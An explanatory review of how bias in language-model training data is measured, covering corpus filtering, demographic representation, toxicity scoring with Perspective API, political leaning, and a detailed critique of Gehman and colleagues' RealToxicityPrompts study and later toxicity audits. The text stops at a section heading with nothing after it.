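# Bias in the Training Data of Language Models: Studies of Demographic Representation, Toxicity and Political Leaning

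## What bias in training data means and how it can be measured

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting one word, or fragment of a word, after another. They learn from very large collections of text, most of it copied from the web. Bias in such a collection means a systematic skew. The collection may mention some groups of people far more often than others, contain a lot of abusive text, or include more documents from one side of politics than from the other. Researchers have tried, mostly since 2020, to measure these skews and how much they affect what models write. The results depend heavily on what a study counts and on what researchers think an unskewed collection would look like.

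### How a model gets its text

The raw material for training data is usually Common Crawl, a public archive that has gathered more than 250 billion web pages since 2007. Developers often keep secret what they do with it. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) noted in *Dolma* that the makers of commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their data, and that even the most powerful openly released models came without their training data. Most research is therefore on datasets that have been made public.

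*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gives one of the fullest accounts of how training data is selected. The team started with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, repetitive pages and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 bands of quality and sampled each group at a different rate. In one example, the worst 40 percent of pages are dropped and the best 5 percent appear seven times. They also raised the share of science and software well above its level on the web.

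A pretraining corpus is the body of text on which a model first learns to predict the next word. Olmo 3's corpus contains 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Common Crawl supplies 76 percent of them, academic PDFs 14 percent, computer code 7 percent and Wikipedia 0.04 percent.

Several of these steps call for judgement. A quality filter is a rule or classifier that keeps documents resembling text its makers consider good, and someone has to choose the examples of good text. For Olmo 3, these examples included answers from a question-and-answer forum and conversations between people and chatbots. Soldaini and colleagues called the criteria behind such filters "inherently ideological". A blocklist is a cruder tool that drops any document containing a word on the list.

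A model that has finished pretraining is called a base model. It continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it on example dialogues and on judgements of which of two answers is better. In continued pretraining, researchers train an existing model further on next-word prediction, using documents they choose. Most studies of training data examine the pretraining corpus, although most people only use models that have been through post-training.

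A few corpora come up again and again in those studies:

- WebText is the collection on which OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019: about 8 million pages to which users of the forum site Reddit had linked. OpenWebText is an open replica of similar size. As Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) explain in *RealToxicityPrompts*, its makers took only links from posts with a popularity score of at least 3.
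- C4 is a cleaned portion of Common Crawl, and its makers used a blocklist of obscene and otherwise offensive words.
- *The Pile* (2021) combines 825 gibibytes of English text from 22 sources, with only 18 percent from Common Crawl.
- RefinedWeb consists of web pages alone. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, discarded nearly 90 percent of the documents they started with.
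- Dolma holds three trillion tokens from the web, code, Reddit, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia. The Olmo 3 corpus is its successor.

All of these corpora are mainly or wholly English, and the language filter is one of the steps that remove the most text. It removed about half of the documents that Penedo and colleagues began with, and 61.7 percent of the web data in Dolma by size. So when a study reports who is missing from one of these corpora, it describes gaps in the English-language part of the web and does not count people excluded because they write in another language.

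### Who appears, and in what role

Demographic representation is how often different social groups appear in a text collection. A group can appear as the subject of a text or as its speaker, a distinction Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) make in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. For example, a newspaper profile of a Black athlete mentions a Black person but may not include any words by one.

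Mentions of demographic groups are easier to count than authors from those groups, because researchers can search for words such as "she" and "he" or use a database of names. Authors seldom state their race or sex, so researchers rely on clues such as dialect and location. Many Black Americans speak African American English, which has its own grammar and vocabulary, but not all do, and those who do may not use it all the time. Liang and colleagues used a set of Twitter messages whose compilers had estimated the writers' likely background from their location. Researchers can use both clues to estimate probabilities for a group, but can infer little from them about any single writer.

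Neither count covers the people who select the pages. Reddit users decided by their links and votes which pages entered WebText and OpenWebText, and Gehman and colleagues point out that those users skew male. A page by a woman about women could enter these datasets only after a mostly male group of users had found it worth sharing.

A corpus could mention men and women equally often but still describe them differently, for example by placing the men in laboratories and the women in kitchens. Liang and colleagues call this stereotypical association and measure it by counting how often words for a group occur together with words for, say, an occupation. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, similarly distinguish representational harm, where texts portray a group badly, from allocative harm, in which they include a group's absence. Reducing one harm can increase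 the other, since deleting every page that insults a group improves its average portrayal but also lowers the number of mentions.

### Toxicity and what a score of 0.5 means

Toxicity, unlike representation, is a property of a single text. Most of the studies use the definition from Perspective API, a classifier made by Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition depends on how readers react, which varies from person to person. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85 percent of the comments they rated.

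People can't read billions of pages, so researchers use text classifiers, which are programs that assign a label or a score to a text. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. One of them, Perspective API, was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. It gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. According to Gehman and colleagues, this score can be read as a probability because Perspective's developers calibrated it. In a large set of texts that score 0.5, about half should strike readers as toxic.

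Gehman and colleagues counted a text as toxic if it scored above 0.5, and many others have used the same or a similar threshold. A score above 0.5 means that the text is more likely toxic than not, not that half of it is abusive or that the abuse is moderately bad. Using a threshold also discards information. If the scores are well calibrated, a thousand texts that each score 0.3 should include about 300 toxic ones, but none would be counted.

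Changing a classifier's threshold can greatly change how much text it flags. When Soldaini and colleagues tested filters for hateful and sexual content on Dolma's web pages, a threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5 and 7.3 percent of the text, while a threshold of 0.0004 removed between 29.1 and 34.9 percent. A percentage of "toxic text" therefore means little without the classifier and threshold that produced it. The classifiers' errors also affect some groups more than others.

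### Political leaning

Political leaning is the classification of a document as left, right or neutral. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) use these three labels in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* and acknowledge that the labels miss some distinctions. "Neutral" covers a recipe, a centrist editorial and a dry account of a tax system alike. In the paper's own tax example, a few added sentences about the system's inefficiencies would make the account a political document.

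Stance is narrower than leaning and means support for or opposition to a given policy, such as more restrictive migration rules. Researchers can look for it in both documents and a model's answers, which makes it more useful than leaning for comparing a corpus with a model. But leaning also covers political documents that address none of the listed policies. Both measures depend on where and when researchers draw the line between left and right.

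### Skewed compared with what?

A corpus is skewed only relative to a reference distribution, the set of shares that a study treats as unskewed. Liang and colleagues take equal shares as their default, so that a text collection is balanced when it mentions each group equally often, though their method accepts other references. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, instead compare a dataset with a chosen population. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

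D = Σ p(a) · log [ p(a) / q(a) ]

Here p(a) is group a's share of the dataset and q(a) is its share of the population. The sum is zero when the two sets of shares are equal and grows as they differ more.

Zhang and colleagues apply this to WinoBias, a test set for gender stereotypes about jobs. It gives each of 40 occupations exactly 2.5 percent of its sentences, so it is perfectly balanced by the standard of equal shares. American labour statistics put teachers at 6.9 percent and some other occupations below 1 percent, and compared with those figures the dataset is clearly skewed, with a divergence of 0.16. This is not a defect in WinoBias, because its makers wanted to test every occupation equally.

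A third possible reference point is online content as a whole. Gehman and colleagues compared the toxicity of their corpora with an earlier estimate that between 0.1 and 3 percent of online content is abusive or toxic. This standard is lenient, because a corpus of 8 million pages with a toxic share of 1 percent would fall within that range and still contain 80,000 toxic pages.

The choice of reference matters most for claims about who is missing. Stranisci and Hardmeier drew samples from an August 2024 web crawl and looked up the people named in them in Wikidata, a public database. Women made up about 21 percent of the mentions. People whom the study classes as "post-colonial" by birthplace or ethnic group, among them African Americans, made up about 16 percent. Women fall almost 30 percentage points short of both an equal share and their share of the population. For people of post-colonial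 origin, the shortfall is much larger when measured against the world population, most of which lives outside the West, than against an even split. If the web itself is the reference, there is no shortfall for either group, because the sample is the web as the crawler found it.

The right reference point depends on the purpose. Equal shares suit a test of whether a model treats groups alike. Population shares suit a complaint that a corpus leaves people out, provided one says which population. Shares online suit a study of what the corpus builders themselves added or removed. Choosing a reference point for politics is harder, because it is not obvious that left and right should have equal numbers of documents or numbers proportional to their votes. Ceron and colleagues report the ratio between the two and explicitly decline to argue that it should be even.

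### Where each kind of study enters

Skew can arise at any stage between society and a model's output. Some people write more than others, and some are written about more. The web preserves only part of this writing, and a crawler collects only part of the web. Filters turn the crawl into a corpus, and training turns the corpus into a model. Post-training and the user's prompt then shape the output. No single kind of study covers all these stages.

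A corpus audit directly counts or classifies the documents in a corpus. It can establish what a model was trained on, but not what the model learned from it. Audits of large corpora usually work from samples, and the sampling error can be small. Ceron and colleagues drew 500,000 documents from the Olmo 3 corpus, and at that size the sampling error for a category that makes up 4 percent of documents is about plus or minus 0.05 percentage points. Classifier errors are a much greater concern than sampling error.

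A before-and-after filter comparison runs a filter over a body of text and checks who or what it removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier used this method to test how seven filters affected the named people in their samples. Researchers can attribute a loss to a particular filter because nothing else has changed. The method cannot show whether the loss alters a model's behaviour, and it does not measure any skew already present in the crawl.

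Output tests look for bias in a model's answers rather than in its training data. Liang and colleagues gave 30 models the same set of tasks and scored their free-text answers for bias and toxicity. Such tests measure what users may encounter, and they work on models whose training data is secret. But they cannot identify the cause of bias, because a slanted answer might come from the pretraining corpus, post-training or the wording of the prompt.

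A data-to-output correlation combines an audit of the training data with a test of the model's output. For each of eight policy areas, Ceron and colleagues compared the balance of supporting and opposing documents in a corpus with the answers of the model trained on it. Such a study can show that the two vary together but not that one causes the other, and Ceron and colleagues call their correlations "associative rather than causal". The correlation can also mislead because, if all large corpora lean the same way on the same issues, a model's answers will match a corpus it was not trained on about as well as the one it was.

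A training experiment is the only method in which researchers change the data and observe the effect on the model. Soldaini and colleagues used this method to choose Dolma's filters. They trained models of identical design on differently filtered text, so any consistent difference between the models had to come from the data. They tested reading and reasoning skills, but the same method can be used to study bias. Training large models is expensive, so theirs had only 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when many models in use had between 7 and 70 billion, and they stopped training early, at 150 billion tokens. Such an experiment can show that a change in the data causes a change in a small model, but the effect in a much larger model may differ in size or be absent.

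## Gehman et al. (2020): toxic text in the data behind GPT-2

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published the first large-scale analysis of toxic text in GPT-2's training data. They scored the documents in WebText and its open copy for toxicity, gave five language models about 100,000 unfinished sentences to complete, and trained GPT-2 further on documents selected as toxic or nontoxic. Only the further training tests whether toxic data causes toxic output.

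### Two corpora of 8 million documents

WebText, GPT-2's training data, contains 40 gigabytes of text, and OpenWebText contains 38. Both corpora draw on Reddit links gathered over partly overlapping periods. To measure how much they share, Gehman and colleagues broke every document into overlapping strings of five characters and searched for pairs with nearly the same set of strings. At least 2.3 million WebText documents, about 29 percent, also appear in OpenWebText. Only OpenWebText records each document's web address, so the researchers could identify the source sites of these shared documents but not of the rest of WebText.

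Perspective API gave a toxicity score of 0.5 or more to 4.3 percent of the documents in WebText (roughly 340,000) and 2.1 percent of those in OpenWebText (roughly 170,000).

WebText was the more toxic of the two, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit forums. Gehman and colleagues remark on this but do not explain it. The blocklist did not filter pages by their content, so a page shared on a blocked forum could still enter the corpus through a link on another one. The different collection periods may also matter. The comparison cannot show that the blocklist failed, because nobody measured WebText without it. Without the blocklist, the toxic share might have been higher still, say 6 percent.

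The two-to-one ratio also depends on which of Perspective's labels is used. Besides toxicity, the researchers scored both corpora for seven other attributes. WebText is much worse on severe toxicity (4.1 percent of documents against 1.4) and somewhat worse on profanity, insults and sexual content. But OpenWebText has more threats (5.5 percent against 4.2), more flirtation (7.9 against 4.3) and slightly more identity attacks (5.5 against 5.0). Identity attacks, which are hateful comments that target someone because of their identity, are the most relevant label for a reader who cares about bias against groups.

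WebText's 4.3 percent is above the 0.1 to 3 percent that Gehman and colleagues treat as the "natural" rate of toxicity online. But that range is a poor basis for comparison because it comes from a study in which people labeled tweets, *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018). A tweet is a sentence or two long, while a web document can run to thousands of words, so there is no reason to expect the same share of each to be abusive. The figure for GPT-1, an earlier OpenAI model trained on about 7,000 books, has a similar problem. Gehman and colleagues found 9.1 percent of a sample from those books toxic, but they scored 100,000 single sentences rather than whole documents.

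To check the classifier, three of the authors judged the toxicity of 100 OpenWebText documents themselves. They report 88 percent pairwise agreement with Perspective's scores and a correlation of 0.83. This is enough to show that high-scoring documents tend to be more toxic than low-scoring ones, but not to establish a share of 2 or 4 percent. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 in every 100 harmless documents would find 2 percent toxicity in a corpus that had none, and a check on 100 documents can't rule out an error rate of that size.

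### Unreliable news sites and banned forums

Many of the most common sources in OpenWebText are news sites. For *Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources*, Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues (2018) had collected ratings of 1,066 news sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets by hand. It rated 542 of them high for factual reliability, 268 mixed and 256 low. Gehman and colleagues matched these ratings to OpenWebText's web addresses and found that less reliable sites tended to have a larger share of toxic documents. The tendency was moderate, with many exceptions. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.35. Unreliable sites also contributed fewer documents than reliable ones, so removing them from a corpus would not remove all the toxic news.

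At least 272,000 of the documents in both WebText and OpenWebText came from sites of low or mixed reliability. Gehman and colleagues describe this as 12 percent of the shared documents that have a reliability rating, but 272,000 is 12 percent of all 2.3 million shared documents. Many of those presumably have no rating, so the share among rated documents is probably higher.

The link between unreliable news and toxicity may also partly reflect partisanship. Baly and colleagues note that sites on the extreme left and extreme right tend to score low for factual reporting, and the audit does not separate the two factors.

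The researchers used public archives of Reddit to see where users had posted each link. At least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, about 3 percent, had been linked on forums that Reddit later banned or "quarantined" (restricted access to). These documents were substantially more toxic than the rest. Using the overlap between OpenWebText and GPT-2's training data, Gehman and colleagues also found that GPT-2 was trained on at least 40,000 documents linked on The_Donald, a quarantined forum, and 4,000 linked on WhiteRights, a banned one.

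These numbers are easy to overinterpret. Both corpora contain the pages that Reddit users linked to, not what the users wrote. An ordinary newspaper article counts among the 40,000 if someone posted it on The_Donald, and the same article may have appeared on a dozen other forums. One of the two examples that Gehman and colleagues print, with a toxicity score of 0.84, is an excerpt from a page linked on The_Donald. In it, the writer complains that the left tolerates misogyny against conservative women, and repeats a string of insults about Melania Trump. The insults seem to be there as evidence for the complaint, and a single toxicity score doesn't distinguish abuse from text that quotes abuse to object to it.

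### How the prompts work

To test the models, Gehman and colleagues built *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of sentence beginnings. They split OpenWebText into sentences, kept those between 64 and 1,024 characters long, and scored each one for toxicity. They drew 25,000 sentences from each of four score bands: below 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.75, and above 0.75. A random sample would have been nearly all harmless. After removing non-English text, they cut each sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt, and scored the two halves separately with Perspective. The prompts average about 12 tokens. The final set has 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones.

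A model then writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. It picks its words partly at random, so the continuations differ. Two numbers summarise the result:

Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j)

Toxicity probability = (1/N) Σᵢ [ maxⱼ s(i, j) ≥ 0.5 ]

Here s(i, j) is the toxicity score of continuation j of prompt i, N is the number of prompts, and the square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation in 25 that counts as toxic.

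The name "toxicity probability" is misleading because the metric is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, rather than the share of continuations that are toxic. GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts. If every continuation had the same chance q of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be 1 − (1 − q)²⁵, and a value of 0.48 would need a q of only 2.6 percent. The true average is higher because some prompts are riskier than others, but the published summary does not include the size of the difference.

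The term "non-toxic" also needs care, because many of the non-toxic prompts are the beginnings of toxic sentences. About 50,000 of the sampled sentences, or half, were toxic as a whole, but there are only 21,744 toxic prompts. The other toxic sentences must have become toxic only in their second half. Even if every sentence lost in processing was toxic, at least 27,000 of the 77,272 non-toxic prompts, or 35 percent, come from toxic sentences. One example in the paper is "So, I'm starting to think she's full". No word in it is offensive, but any competent English speaker can guess how it might end, and a model that predicts text well should predict the same ending. The result for non-toxic prompts therefore applies to a deliberately difficult set of openings and is a poor guide to how often GPT-2 would turn abusive in the middle of an ordinary text.

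### Five models with nearly the same scores

Gehman and colleagues tested three generations of OpenAI's GPT models and Salesforce's CTRL. CTRL takes a "control code" at the start of a text that sets the kind of text it produces. The researchers ran it with the code for web links and with the code for Wikipedia, and they treat these as two separate models, CTRL and CTRL-Wiki.

| Model | Training text | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
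|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Books | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | Common Crawl, web text, books, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL | Mixed, with web code | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL-Wiki | Mixed, with Wikipedia code | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

The prompt affected the toxicity of the output far more than the choice of model did. GPT-3 had about 1,400 times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 tested, but their toxicity scores were almost identical. For 1,225 of the prompts, all five models produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9.

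The models differed more without a prompt. Each could still be expected to produce a text with a toxicity score above 0.5 within 100 attempts, but GPT-1 needed fewer attempts and CTRL-Wiki was much less toxic than the others. Gehman and colleagues connect GPT-1's result to toxic sentences in the books it was trained on and conclude that models acquire toxicity from their pretraining data. This is plausible, but the comparison gives it little support because GPT-1 also differed from the other models in size and design, and five models are too few to separate these influences.

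CTRL-Wiki was trained on much more than Wikipedia. Gehman and colleagues wrongly call it surprising that CTRL-Wiki was about as toxic as the others when prompted, "even though it was trained on just Wikipedia", although they themselves describe CTRL as a single model that they ran with two codes. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) describe training it on 140 gigabytes of text that included Wikipedia in four languages, books, news, Amazon reviews, posts from 45 Reddit forums and OpenWebText itself. Each stretch of text began with a code for its source, and the Wikipedia code just makes the model continue in the style of that source.

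The result is therefore unsurprising. CTRL-Wiki was trained on the corpus that supplied the prompts, and when a prompt looked like web text, the model continued in that style. The study includes no model with clean training data, so we cannot tell from it whether such a model would avoid toxic continuations of these prompts. CTRL-Wiki's low toxicity without a prompt shows less than the authors suggest. It is evidence that one model can keep the styles of different sources separate and reproduce a milder one on request, but not that training a model on milder data makes its output milder.

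Researchers have continued to use the prompts long after these models were superseded. Liang and colleagues used a sample of them in their tests. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) found that a newer version of Perspective rated only 11,676 of the prompts toxic, down from 21,744. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) used 1,200 toxic prompts from the set to compare reasoning models with models that simply follow instructions.

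The toxicity levels measured in 2020 do not apply to current assistants. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that toxic prompts still led every model tested to produce toxic text, but that post-trained versions, such as Mistral 7B Instruct, were consistently less toxic than their base models. The figures from the two studies are not directly comparable, because "toxicity probability" means an average score over several outputs in the 2026 paper and the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 in the 2020 paper.

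### Training GPT-2 on more or less toxic text

The study's best evidence about cause comes from an experiment that Gehman and colleagues present mainly as a remedy for toxic output. They ranked OpenWebText's documents by toxicity and took about 150,000 from each end. The least toxic set had an average score of 0.02, with no document above 0.032, and the most toxic set averaged 0.59. None of the prompts came from these documents. The researchers then continued pretraining one copy of GPT-2 on the harmless set and another on the toxic set, with three passes through the documents.

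Gehman et al. tried four other ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One was to train it on a random sample of documents, each starting with a toxic or non-toxic label, and then put the non-toxic label before every prompt. The other three change how the model picks its words without retraining it. A word filter blocks a list of swearwords and slurs, vocabulary shifting makes words associated with harmless text more likely, and a method called PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state while it writes. The table gives the toxicity probability for each version.

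| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Further training on harmless documents | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Further training on toxic documents | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Further training with toxicity labels | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Word filter | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

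On non-toxic prompts, further training on harmless documents lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.23, while further training on toxic documents raised it to 0.77. Both copies began as the same model and were trained the same way on the same number of documents, so the difference must come from the documents rather than from further training itself. Comparisons between GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL do not allow that conclusion because those models differ in too many ways.

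After the training, both copies were only slightly worse than the original at predicting WebText documents that the researchers had set aside. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was 18.0 for the original, 18.6 for the harmless copy and 18.5 for the toxic copy.

It is less certain what about the documents made the difference. The least toxic 2 percent of the web surely differs from the most toxic 2 percent in subject and style as well as in rudeness. If the harmless set consisted largely of technical manuals and recipes, for example, GPT-2 may have become milder because it wrote more about those subjects. Perspective also both chose the documents and scored the results. Any harmless phrase that it mistakes for abuse would be rare in one training set and common in the other, and the models' toxicity scores would depend partly on how often they repeated it. A fairer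 test would have matched the two sets by topic and had people judge the output.

The experiment also compares only extremes, the least and most toxic 2 percent of a web corpus. In practice, corpus builders need to know whether it matters that a corpus is 4 percent toxic rather than 2 percent, and the experiment included no intermediate mixtures that could show this. It also tested only the effect of text that the model saw last, and only on a small GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, came closer to the practical question by training larger models from scratch on filtered versions of C4. Their strictest filter reduced the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.17, so less toxic training data also leads to less toxic output when the toxic text is missing from the start.

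After extra training on harmless documents, GPT-2's toxicity probability with toxic prompts was still 0.59. Gehman and colleagues wonder whether a model can ever fully "forget" what it learned earlier, since it may retain toxic examples more strongly than others. The experiment can't settle this, because 150,000 documents are a small addition to 8 million, and more of them might have had a larger effect. The word filter removed the listed swearwords and slurs but lowered the probability only from 0.48 to 0.43, which means that GPT-2 could easily reach a high toxicity score without those words.

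PPLM's figures are not comparable with the others in the table, although they make it look like the best method. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, so the researchers generated only 10 per prompt, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. If all prompts were equally risky, a probability of 0.17 over 10 continuations would become 0.37 over 25, which is worse than the 0.23 from further training. Prompts are not equally risky, so the figure for 25 continuations is somewhere between 0.17 and 0.37, and PPLM could be better or worse than further training.

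### What the scores leave out

All the results for model output depend on Perspective even more than the audit does, and Perspective performed worse on model output than on human writing. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 texts by GPT-2, their agreement with the classifier was 80 percent and the correlation 0.65, compared with 88 percent and 0.83 for human writing. Welbl and colleagues found that one reason was the 20-token limit, which can cut a word in two and make a harmless word look like a rude one. After heavy filtering of a model's training data or output, their human raters judged most high-scoring continuations to be false alarms.

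Some of these errors affect particular groups. Gehman and colleagues estimated how likely each prompt was to be in African American English and found that this likelihood rose slightly with the toxicity score (the correlation was 0.16 for prompts and 0.21 for the original second halves of the sentences). They took this to confirm earlier research showing that Perspective wrongly flags the dialect. They also warned that filtering a corpus with Perspective could remove text by African American authors and make models worse at handling it. Their own check on model quality would have missed this damage because it averages over all of WebText. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested for it directly and found that methods of this kind made models disproportionately worse at predicting harmless tweets in African American English and tweets that mention minorities.

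A toxicity score also doesn't identify the target. The audit gives the share of documents that contain identity attacks but does not break it down by women, Muslims, gay people or any other group. The closest the researchers come is a test with six words. If a prompt contained "woman", "gay" or "black", GPT-2 was a little more likely to use such words in its continuation, and the effect was weaker for "man", "straight" and "white". This test measures repetition rather than hostility. The researchers also acknowledge that their tool may miss subtle bias, such as prejudice in polite language. A page arguing in measured prose that women make poor engineers could score close to zero.

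The study covers only English text. Its findings about sources apply only to the part of WebText that overlaps with OpenWebText, so Gehman et al. give them as minimum figures.

The paper also does not report political leaning, although the researchers could have studied it. The ratings by Baly and colleagues include both the reliability grades that Gehman and colleagues used and a score for every news site on a seven-point scale from extreme left to extreme right. The project's web page, the Allen Institute for AI's *Real Toxicity Prompts*, mentions a comparison of news sources with political ratings from AllSides, a company that classifies media outlets. The paper reports no result from this comparison, so the study does not establish how much of GPT-2's news came from the left and how much from the right.

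## Later counts of toxic text and the errors of the tools that score it

Since 2020, researchers have counted toxic text in more than a dozen corpora, and their results range from 0.01 percent of documents to 17 percent. Much of this range comes from differences in the tools and counting rules rather than in the corpora. The clearest case is OpenWebText, in which Gehman and colleagues found 2.1 percent of documents toxic and a later audit found 16.5 percent.

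### Audits from 2021 to 2023

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, examined Common Crawl before any corpus builder had filtered it. They took a random 1 percent of the files from the crawl of November and December 2020 and filtered them by language, which left 5.8 million pages. They used three tools to look for hate speech, a narrower category than toxicity. HateSonar, a simple statistical classifier trained on posts from Twitter and web forums, flagged 4.0 percent of the pages. Delimit, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.2 percent. A list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.4 percent.

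The similarity of the three figures is weaker confirmation than it looks. For the word list, Luccioni and Viviano required at least three matches per page because such lists produce many false alarms. Requiring one match would have raised the share to 17.8 percent, and requiring ten would have lowered it to 1.2 percent. The tools also flagged different kinds of page. The word list found racial slurs, HateSonar also picked up debates about racial supremacy, and many of Delimit's pages were pornography that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. The three sets of pages could together cover from 6 to nearly 16 percent of the sample, depending on how much they overlap.

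Elazar and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, measured toxic text in ten corpora in two ways. They ran a classifier, trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter, on every sentence and counted a document as toxic if any sentence was flagged. They also counted documents that contained any term from a list of offensive terms. By the classifier, OpenWebText had the highest share of toxic documents, at 16.5 percent, followed by a collection of academic papers at 10.5 percent. By the word list, a different collection of academic papers ranked highest, at 17 percent.

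Academic papers probably had a high rate because they are long, not because they are the most abusive writing in these corpora. A rule that needs only one flagged sentence is more likely to flag a long document. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in every thousand, it will flag 2 percent of harmless pages with 20 sentences and 18 percent of harmless papers with 200. Image captions, the shortest texts in the study, had a rate of only 1.1 percent.

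In C4, the word list found offensive terms in 0.01 percent of documents, while the classifier flagged 5.75 percent. C4's makers had already used a blocklist to delete pages, so a similar list was bound to find little. Across the whole corpus, the list found 47 offensive terms unrelated to minorities, compared with 3.55 million in OpenWebText, which is about a twentieth of C4's size. C4 still contained 158,000 terms that the list classes as possibly offensive references to minorities.

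The pages that only the classifier flagged may contain abuse in clean language, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, or they may be false alarms. For email addresses and phone numbers, the researchers checked 100 matches by hand in most corpora and scaled their counts down accordingly, but they report no such check for toxicity.

Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) counts only about 0.2 percent of documents as toxic. Meta scored a random tenth of the English pretraining data with HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language that it had trained further on machine-written statements about minority groups. It scored each line, averaged the scores for each document, and counted a document as toxic if its average was at least 0.5. Meta had chosen not to remove toxic text from this corpus, partly to avoid accidentally losing text about some demographic groups. C4 had been filtered with a blocklist, yet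 Elazar and colleagues' classifier found a rate there more than twenty times as high.

Averaging probably explains much of this. If a 50-line page has five abusive lines that score 0.9 and the rest score 0.02, its average is 0.11. Meta's method would count that page as harmless, while a rule that needs only one toxic sentence would count it as toxic. Meta concluded that its data contained "a small amount of toxicity", but the figure shows only that few documents are abusive from beginning to end.

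### Toxic text and text about a harmful topic

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tried to separate pages that promote hatred from pages that report on it, which none of these audits does. They took a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered corpus, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label every page as safe, topical or toxic in five areas: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-harm. A topical page discusses a harmful subject without promoting it. For example, a clinical guide to eating disorders is topical, while a page that encourages anorexia is toxic.

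The two kinds of page share much of their vocabulary, so a tool that flags pages for words such as "suicide" will flag both. A filter built on such a tool would delete medical advice and history along with the abuse. A model trained on the remaining text would have fewer examples of how to discuss these subjects.

| Corpus | Toxic, all areas | Topical, all areas | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence |
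|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

C4 had about nine topical pages on hate and violence for every toxic one. If a tool flagged every page on the subject, about 90 percent of the flagged pages would be news, history and similar material. This may partly explain why Luccioni and Viviano found hate speech on 4 to 6 percent of Common Crawl pages, while Mendu and colleagues found toxic hate and violence on 0.2 percent. Topical pages were more common in the two filtered corpora. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to filters that drop shopping sites and keep more news, health and law.

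"Toxic" also has a different meaning in this study. More than half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl were sexual, and others sold drugs or spread false health claims. A politely written page against vaccination could count as toxic here but score close to zero on Perspective API.

To test the labels, two experts classified 491 pages by hand. GPT-4o found 79 percent of the pages they considered toxic, and 87 percent of its toxic labels were right. For hate and violence, the figures were 61 and 73 percent. The main difficulty was pages that report someone's hateful statement without endorsing it, which the scheme is meant to protect. With the same instructions, Google's Gemini 2 Flash found 55 percent of the toxic pages, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3 percent.

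### Why the rates cannot be compared

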